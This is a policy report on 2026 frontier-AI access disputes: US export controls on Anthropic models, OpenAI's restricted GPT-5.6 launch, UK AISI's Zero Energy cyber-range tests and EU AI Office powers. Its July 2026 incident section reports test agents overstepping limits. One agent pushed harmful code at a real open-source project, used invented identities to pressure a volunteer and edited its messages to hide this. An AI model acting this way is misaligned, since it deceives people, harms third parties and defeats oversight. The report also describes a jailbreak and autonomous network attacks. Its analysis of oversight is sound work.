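The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. The researchers behind the demonstration reportedly worked at Amazon, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable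 5, clearing the model’s return*.

A senior administration official said that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release had led to the export controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

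Most of the public detail about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing it down. The company's main objection was that if one narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a model, hardly any current model could stay on sale. That objection does not depend on Anthropic's account of the jailbreak. The best reply is that a jailbreak matters more when the model behind the safeguards is stronger, and Fable 5 was built on the most capable cyber model Anthropic had released. Officials could have supported that reply by showing what the jailbreak allowed Fable 5 to do that GPT-5.5 could not. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

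The government relaxed the controls in two steps, which are easy to confuse because the models became available again in an order readers might not expect.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 27 June | Still off | Anthropic announces its return to a selected group in the US |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls |
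| 1 July | Back worldwide, with reduced usage limits until 7 July | Available again to its selected users |

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the model with fewer safeguards came back first, but only for a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Foreign organisations had to wait for the second step. After 30 June neither model needed an export licence. Mythos 5 still wasn't on general sale, but that had been Anthropic's own policy since the launch.

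In return, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. It also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. It had already done this with Fable 5, so the promise mostly turned an existing practice into a public commitment. A plan to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google may matter more, because Anthropic and the government had disagreed about severity and had no agreed way to settle it.

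### Why an export control reaches other governments

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company supplies sensitive goods or technology, such as weapons parts or advanced chips, to foreigners. A frontier model usually stays on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, while customers abroad send it requests and receive answers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that they might have to treat these requests as exports of a service. They might also have to control "deemed exports", in which a foreign employee or contractor uses the model, even in the United States.

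The directive applied to foreign nationals, including those working for other governments' ministries and cybersecurity agencies, and the wording that Anthropic published has no exception for allies. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but under that wording its British staff could no longer use the model after 12 June. The Commerce Department did not need to consult the British or any other government, because it was giving an order to an American company about its own service.

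In June, people who were already using Fable 5 in their work lost it overnight, and no contract with Anthropic could have protected them. Their dependence differed from that in the Mythos Preview case, where European banks and agencies had been waiting for access they had never had. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that such cut-offs will push governments to develop their own models or rely more on open-weight ones, including Chinese ones. The US government can't switch off a downloaded model, though open models usually trail the frontier by some months.

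Within days, European leaders met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian, France. They did not discuss the directive, according to RUSI, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive about access.

### GPT-5.6

Anthropic's models were still offline when OpenAI prepared to launch GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked the company to start with only a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved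 the model.

OpenAI complied and opened a preview on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of organisations given access at around 20. Officials reportedly approved customers case by case. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* says the administration believed the delay would let American intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and "rogue foreign governments" could use the model. Friendly governments also had to wait, unless they were in the preview or had a separate arrangement with OpenAI. The company's announcement does not name the preview partners.

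The comparison with Mythos was reasonable, at least on OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing while producing about a third as much text. Sol also found bugs in the browsers Chromium and Firefox, but it did not build a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested.

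OpenAI said it did not want this process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users who needed them, including cyber defenders and "global partners". OpenAI accepted the limits as the best route to a wide release within weeks. The administration cleared the broad launch by 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

The agencies did not finish the framework that the executive order called for until about 1 August, so neither Anthropic's shutdown nor OpenAI's limited launch took place under it.

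### Voluntary review or licensing

The administration's position rests on a sentence in the order under which nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer therefore doesn't violate the order if it shows the government nothing before release. An article in Just Security adds that the order could not lawfully have created such a requirement. The president would have needed a new law from Congress or authority under an existing statute, and the order cites no such statute.

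Adam Conner makes the opposing case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps let the government set the standard for a model and decide who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to its "voluntary" limits two weeks after the government shut down the best models of its main rival, Anthropic, and Conner thinks every developer will now see export controls as an implicit threat. The Center, a think tank often critical of Trump, also fears that he could use this power against companies he dislikes. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

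According to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with the government on the launch since before the Anthropic shutdown. Fear of the same treatment therefore can't fully explain its cooperation, which makes the case weaker evidence of coercion. Still, Altman told staff that this arrangement was not OpenAI's preferred long-term approach, and the company waited for the government's approval before releasing the model widely.

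The Anthropic case is clearer. From 12 to 30 June, the company needed the government's permission to serve foreign users, until the Commerce Secretary announced that it no longer needed an export licence. The order's disclaimer covers only what that section of the order authorises, so it doesn't limit what Commerce can do under export law. The administration can therefore truthfully call its review voluntary, but a developer that refuses it still has reason to worry about losing access to its foreign customers.

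The word "licensing" is too generous in one respect, because someone applying for a licence can normally find out the criteria and how to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release. Some critics want stronger requirements that are better designed. Another Just Security article calls the signed order's benchmark a sturdy foundation for reviewing models, but says the administration should have been willing to make the review binding. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

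For the largest American developers, the arrangement probably works much like a licence for models with strong cyber abilities. The best evidence against this would be a developer declining the review, releasing such a model anyway and facing no consequences, but there is no public example of this so far.

### The unpublished framework

The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The White House showed it to selected technology companies in August but has not published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. The government released 132 pages in mid-September, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

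On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found on the central questions. It did so despite reaching an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It claimed exemptions including those for national security, confidential business information and legal advice to the president, and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

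The government had to provide an index of the records it withheld, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes. Twenty-eight of the 30 records are messages to AI companies identifying the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office, so companies apparently propose customers and officials clear them.

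The earliest of these messages is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's preview, and the latest is from 17 September. Officials were therefore clearing partners five weeks before the framework was finished. The index does not name the companies or models, but the dates suggest that the framework formalized an existing practice.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Foreign spies could use a list of early users to choose whom to hack, and a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well, or badly, on them. These reasons apply much less to the rules, such as how long a review lasts or what a company can do if it disagrees with the result. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

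Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Liu proposes that the assessments be reviewed by federally funded research centres, which already hold security clearances and don't depend on developers for money. Liu also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

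### Does secrecy favour large companies?

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers (Stan, 2026, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*). The White House had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its August briefings. A large developer that has read the rules can plan its launch around them, while a small one may not know whether its next model will need a review.

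The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence of harm so far. The companies known to have lost sales or time are Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest. Few small developers are likely to train a model with cyber abilities close to those of Mythos, so the threshold may not affect them for a while. It could affect open-weight developers sooner. The staged process assumes that a developer can withdraw access if something goes wrong, but open-weight developers can't do that once they have released the weights. They have the most to gain from knowing where the threshold lies, yet they were mostly absent when officials explained the rules.

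Large customers have a clearer advantage. More than 100 American companies and agencies got Mythos 5 back early and could use it to search their own systems while other users waited. RUSI points out that a close relationship with the government may also help a developer win public contracts.

### What foreign governments learn

The order lets agencies share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" but does not mention foreign governments. Because the threshold is classified and the partner lists are secret, a government outside the United States can't find out from public sources how a model scored or who already has it. Other governments may not know that a model is under review unless a developer or an official discloses it. American intelligence agencies may privately pass some results to close allies, which the order does not forbid, but there is no public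 record of them doing so under the framework.

A foreign government might instead ask the developer for the model itself. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists whether the framework prevents such sharing among the points that remain unclear. The question became more pressing, even for AISI, the foreign institute with the best access, when the White House tried in September to have American reviewers go first.

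Foreign governments get some indirect benefits. Any fixes that the Treasury's clearinghouse speeds up also reach foreign users of American software. Governments can also draw conclusions from what Washington does in public. Axios reported on 25 June that American officials considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Mythos, which was a good reason to speed up security updates. The next day OpenAI published a system card with its own test results. Cybersecurity agencies in Europe and Asia could read it at once, but those without access to the model from OpenAI had to wait until after 8 July to check any of the figures.

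## The UK AI Security Institute and its access to new models

The British government has usually been the first outside the United States to test new American models. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of only a handful of organisations that had both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Eleven weeks later, Anthropic launched a model that AISI had not tested.

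### Legal position and resources

AISI has depended on the companies since its origins. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces this to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for jobs and national security. He announced the institute that November, and the government described it to Parliament in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper that could not give it legal powers over the companies.

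The AI Security Institute (AISI) is still a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It can't demand a model, fine a developer or delay a launch, and it has not asked for such powers. In October 2026 it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to contribute its expertise to standards the industry develops with others.

Some members of Parliament think voluntary commitments are too weak. One asked a minister whether those made through AISI were enough, given warnings that advanced AI could be as dangerous as nuclear or biological weapons. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that Britain already regulates AI "at the point of use" and had taken new powers over chatbots. But rules of that kind apply when people use a product, so they don't give AISI access to a model before launch.

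Parliament has also had trouble getting a meeting with AISI itself. The chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite until that week.

AISI is well funded for a body with so little formal power. According to Stan, Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says it has more overall capacity than CAISI. Neither comparison includes figures for staff, budget or computing power, so both are better read as informed opinion. The latest British Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, according to the Prime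 Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AISI's share of that money is unclear.

CAISI has some advantages that a larger budget wouldn't give AISI, including classified test facilities and a government that can put a developer's models under export controls. AISI's closest equivalent is its working relationship with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, which has helped it design and secure its tests.

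### Building the Zero Energy range

On 1 December 2026, AISI published its most demanding cyber test so far. The test used a new cyber range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range.

Each of AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak route that the builders had planted for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a new range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. A failure on Zero Energy might only mean that no way in existed, whereas a model that failed on an earlier range had missed a route that was there. A success is more informative than before, because the model has found a weakness that the network's designers missed.

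For that to be true, the network has to be reasonably secure. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC reviewed the security architecture, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The designers also worked out in advance how an attacker might proceed and added defences against it, a process called threat modelling. The network had three separately managed parts (corporate, management and research). It encrypted or signed internal traffic, had a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts, and ran attack-detection software on its machines.

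Each model started on a computer connected to this network, without a username or password for the network. AISI told the model to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part, but gave no hints about how to do it. Recovering a stored form of the chief administrator's password counted as proof of control.

### What access the test required

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI let AISI switch off the cyber safeguards that customers normally encounter. Nothing in the published description suggests that AISI needed to see inside the models, so what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access would have been enough with those safeguards off.

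AISI had four days to test OpenAI's newest model, far less than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. It ran its tests between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November.

The median run took 15.4 hours. Twelve runs of that length would take nearly eight days one after another, so AISI must have run several at once to finish in four. It therefore needed a high usage limit as well as permission to use the model. An evaluator limited to one run at a time would have finished perhaps six in those four days, or two with GPT-6 Astra, whose median run took 42.6 hours.

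The runs were cheap compared with five months' work by security specialists. Twelve attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra, at a median cost of $168, come to about $2,000, and eleven by GPT-6 Astra, at $429, come to about $4,700. These totals are rough, because a median doesn't reflect unusually long runs. A government that wanted to repeat the test would need to find the specialists and persuade OpenAI to let it use an unreleased model without safeguards.

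### The results

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that solved the range | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to solve | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost to solve | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated fault in AISI's infrastructure cut it short. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used that figure, although the typical run took about three times as long.

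The model's twelve successes in twelve attempts suggest that it usually solves the range, though it may not always do so. If its true chance of success were below about 78%, twelve independent runs would all succeed less than 5% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than AISI had in April, when Claude Mythos Preview completed an easier range in three of ten attempts.

The models' methods seem to have surprised AISI as much as their scores. The models formed hypotheses about how the network's defences worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, using knowledge of operating systems, network protocols and cryptography. AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it on any of its earlier ranges. An attacker with this ability could find new weaknesses in a system even after its defenders had fixed every well-known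 one.

De Zoete wrote on X that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people took five months to build the range and the model took five hours to solve it, so some press reports compared different tasks when they said the model had done five months of human work in five hours. Nobody measured how long human attackers would need. The build time matters because, if models solve a new range on their first try, evaluators can no longer use it to tell which model is better at getting in and have to start building the next one.

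The test also provided an outside check on OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber capability. The company's system card placed the model at "Critical", the top level in its safety policy. One criterion for that level is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. AISI said its results supported the rating, so other governments did not have to rely on OpenAI's assessment alone.

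### How realistic was the test?

AISI published a long list of limitations, several of which made the models' task easier. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but in effect they began like an attacker who already has a foothold inside a company. AISI plans to test the intended and actual starting points separately in the next version of the range.

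No human or AI defender monitored the network or responded to the attack, so the test can't show whether the models would have gone unnoticed during 15 hours of activity. AISI had also switched off a set of Windows protections, including one for login details, because they did not work well in the simulation. Their absence may matter quite a lot when the goal is to obtain a password. The machines also had none of the security updates issued since September.

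Zero Energy also differed from a real company in being small and having no cloud services, real users or legacy systems. These differences give an attacker fewer ways in, but also less to search through. AISI noted that a network without cloud services is unusual today.

These limitations weaken any conclusion about how a particular company would fare, but they affect the comparison between the models much less. If all three models had the same head start, it can't explain why the two Astra models succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI cautions that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

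Some choices in the test's design probably made the models look weaker than they are. For example, the models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It has also not yet run other developers' models on Zero Energy, so the results don't show how OpenAI's models compare with Anthropic's or Google's.

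AISI tested the model without its safeguards. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that after the test it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who want fewer restrictions. A member of the public can't simply buy the version AISI tested. But people's safety now depends more on the safeguards, and AISI's test didn't measure how well they work.

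The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), telling organisations that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculation for all of them. The NCSC had reviewed the range's design, so it could judge the result without relying on a developer's summary. Foreign agencies could read AISI's report the same day, but the model had already been on sale for about two weeks.

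### The July 2026 incident

Zero Energy ran without internet access. A few months earlier, in the July incident, agents with internet access had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI was comparing two other cyber ranges, using seven models, and had allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would.

The AI Security Institute counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It invented identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code. Agents also tried to persuade other people to run harmful files, and one publicly posted advice that agents in later runs found and used.

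Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, across 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures are not reliable failure rates for the two models, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not independent, since some agents built on what others had left behind.

On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because a person was alert, not because of any technical barrier. The agents had used the internet connection that AISI gave them and had not broken out of their test environment.

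Part of the cause was poor test design. In some runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond its limits to solve the task. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. But in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions do not fully explain the misbehaviour. AISI also could not tell whether or when the agents understood that they were contacting real people.

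The incident revealed something about Mythos 5 that earlier testing had apparently missed. Both Mythos 5 and its sister model, Fable 5, had launched seven weeks before the incident, after AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards. A few weeks of testing before release can't be expected to find every behaviour that appears in long, difficult tasks, which is a good reason to let evaluators continue testing afterwards.

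The incident also shows that testing can endanger people who have nothing to do with it. AISI is among the most experienced evaluators in the world, yet its live monitoring was inadequate for the models it was running. If more governments test models with the filters off, this could happen in more places, some of which will have weaker security teams. During the pause in high-risk cyber tests that followed, several AISI teams worked with the NCSC to tighten security. Cutting off internet access protects outsiders, but it also makes the test less like a real attack, so the score may understate what a model can do.

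### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, during that pause. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not given the model to AISI first, according to a summary in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The newspaper called it the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access.

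Anthropic has not explained its decision. In its announcement, which Stan quotes, the company limited the model to a group of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to extend access quickly to more partners in the US and abroad. AISI's pause might have limited what it could do with the model in August, and either side might have become more cautious after an Anthropic model misbehaved on AISI's systems in July. But neither has given these as reasons, and AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

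The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI continued to work closely with companies "including Anthropic" and pointed to the GPT-6 Astra test. When Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the report in the House of Commons, Burnham acknowledged that AI posed risks to national security, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

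A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two White House offices that asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 in June. A senior administration official told Politico the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

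Testing second could leave AISI too little time before a launch, even though the request, on its face, concerned only the order of testing. AISI's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra ended four days before the system card came out, and the June executive order allows the US government up to 30 days with a model. If an American review takes up most of the time before a launch, the British test either delays the launch, which the developer won't like, or happens afterwards.

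On 11 October, *The Straits Times* reported that the White House had withdrawn the request. The request began before the first news report on 24 September and may have ended before 11 October, so the 17 days between the two reports do not establish that AISI lost access for that long.

AISI was without Mythos 5.1 for longer. Politico published its report 23 days after the model's launch, and 40 days had passed by 11 October. The withdrawal may not have ended the wait, because it concerned unreleased models and American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1. It is unclear whether AISI has since received the model.

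### Why AISI did not get the model

One view is that this was a decision about one model in a long series rather than a policy. AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April and GPT-6 Astra around the time of the dispute. The Next Web suggested judging by the next launches, since Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception if Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI before release.

The evidence since then is incomplete. In November, OpenAI gave AISI GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, a week before launch, which is evidence that developers are not generally cutting off early access. The more important case is Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, but it is not publicly known whether AISI had access to it before release.

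British officials feared a wider protectionist turn, in which American companies would fall into line with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had expected something like this and called the episode "just the start of what is to come". He thought the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so institutes abroad that depend on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from outside. He considered any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than the next two years "unserious". Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, instead blamed British policy and suggested that Britain might get software sooner if it regulated online speech less.

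The White House request is good evidence for part of this. It covered two companies, and the official quoted by Politico presented it as a standing policy, so Anthropic's decision was probably not an isolated one. The reversal is evidence against the stronger version. An administration determined to keep allies away from American models would probably not have dropped the request within weeks, or have let OpenAI hand over a model it rated "Critical" in November. It seems more likely that the administration wants access first and has not decided how much its allies should get afterwards.

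Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. His point holds whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 for its own reasons or to please the White House, because AISI had no way to get the model.

A legal duty would not necessarily have worked either. Britain could most easily require testing as a condition of selling a model in the country, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone there. A British law also can't override an American export control. An advantage of voluntary access is that a developer may share a model it doesn't plan to sell in Britain, including a version without safeguards, which an ordinary sales law would not cover. Brundage called the withholding a "worrying precedent" partly because of what the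 Americans would lose. If AISI has more capacity than CAISI, a model withheld from AISI gets less testing overall, and American users also bear that risk.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November AISI's two directors wrote to Burnham, warning that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" how far it would go, but believed that, on the current course, AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. A test shortly before launch is poorly suited to measuring this danger. Burnham read out two passages to a parliamentary committee the next day, and the government published the letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), that afternoon.

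An evaluator who receives a finished model for four days can measure how well it attacks a network, but would need to observe the company's work for months to find out how much of the next model's development the current one is doing. Burnham's response partly addressed this need. He proposed four principles for an international agreement, one of which is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. He said these experts could potentially be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Another would have developers disclose what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.

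Burnham, who had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier, said that even some people in the industry now thought governments should intervene. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, was less sure that the companies would cooperate. Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the laboratories would accept such principles. If companies redact an embedded expert's findings, the government may learn of a problem that it can't describe to anyone else.

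The Prime Minister's Office said AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and that Britain would seek an agreement called the "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, but did not announce a law requiring them to accept it.

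## The European Union: legal powers without early access

The European Union is in almost the opposite position to Britain, where AISI gets most new models early but has no legal right to any of them. The EU's AI Office has had the legal power to demand access to a model since 2 August 2026, but there is no public sign that it has used that power. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got one of Anthropic's Mythos models in September, after five months of negotiation.

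### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Act imposes some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and more on providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these providers must assess and reduce the risks and tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

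The power to enforce them came a year later. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps of increasing severity. Under Article 91, the AI Office can require documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if it has too little information to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk to the EU. The Commission can request access through an API (a connection for sending requests to a model and getting answers) or by other technical means, "including source code" (European Commission, *Article 92*). Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*).

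A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for these refusals at 1%, but the European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single maximum for all infringements. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

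The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (20 July 2026) sets out how far access can go. Depending on what the evaluation needs, access can extend to the model's weights, the computers that run it and everything the provider's own employees can reach. This includes white-box access on Charnock and colleagues' scale. The Commission can specify how much capacity its testers get, and it can make the provider switch off any logging of their work so that the provider does not learn the test questions. Neither AISI nor CAISI has a comparable legal right.

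The same regulation lets the Commission act before it opens formal proceedings. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, it can keep a model off the EU market.

The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, left all this in place. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but not the August enforcement date (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no amendments to Articles 92 or 101. As proposed, the Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of products that developers build on their own models, which adds to its workload.

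### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to Tech Policy Press. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Signatories can expect fewer information requests, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

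Under the safety chapter, signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. They also agree to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place the model on the EU market. In it, they explain why they consider the risks acceptable and include any reports from the outside evaluators. They can send the full report up to 15 business days later if they supply an interim one on time.

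Neither commitment gives the AI Office access to an unreleased model. The developer chooses the evaluator and can pick a private company or AISI. A report that arrives on launch day gives the AI Office more detail than a system card might, but almost no extra warning. The deadline also depends on a launch in the EU, so a developer that offers a model only to American partners may not have to submit a report.

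### Five months of talks over Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the AI Office would not have any enforcement powers for another four months. The Commission and Anthropic began meeting soon afterwards and had met four or five times by the end of May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. Most of the national cybersecurity agencies that Politico surveyed in April had made no more progress with Anthropic than the Commission had.

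Early in May, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, covered in the same article, AI Office director Lucilla Sioli confirmed that the office's discussions with Anthropic had not led to access to its model. She still told lawmakers that the office's "analysis of the model" showed significant capabilities and that other models would soon have them too. Without the model, the office presumably based its analysis on Anthropic's documents and other people's tests.

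Other officials at the hearing played down the lack of access. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already repairing their own software successfully with less sophisticated models. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, wanted to "de-mystify" the discussion and get the basics right. One of those basics is NIS2, an EU law on the security of essential services. By one industry body's count, only 21 of the 27 member states had put it into national law.

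OpenAI saw an opportunity and offered the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for the company, made the offer in a letter. Politico reported the talks on 11 May. Osborne said OpenAI had also begun contacting member states and wanted to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and other infrastructure. The EU received the offer without using its legal powers, and the offer made Anthropic's position look worse.

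Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May to press their case. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. An ENISA spokesperson said the model had "been offered but the conditions are still being agreed". According to heise online, one open point was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. An agency that checks its software with a model on another organisation's servers has to send code there, so the EU also had confidential information to protect.

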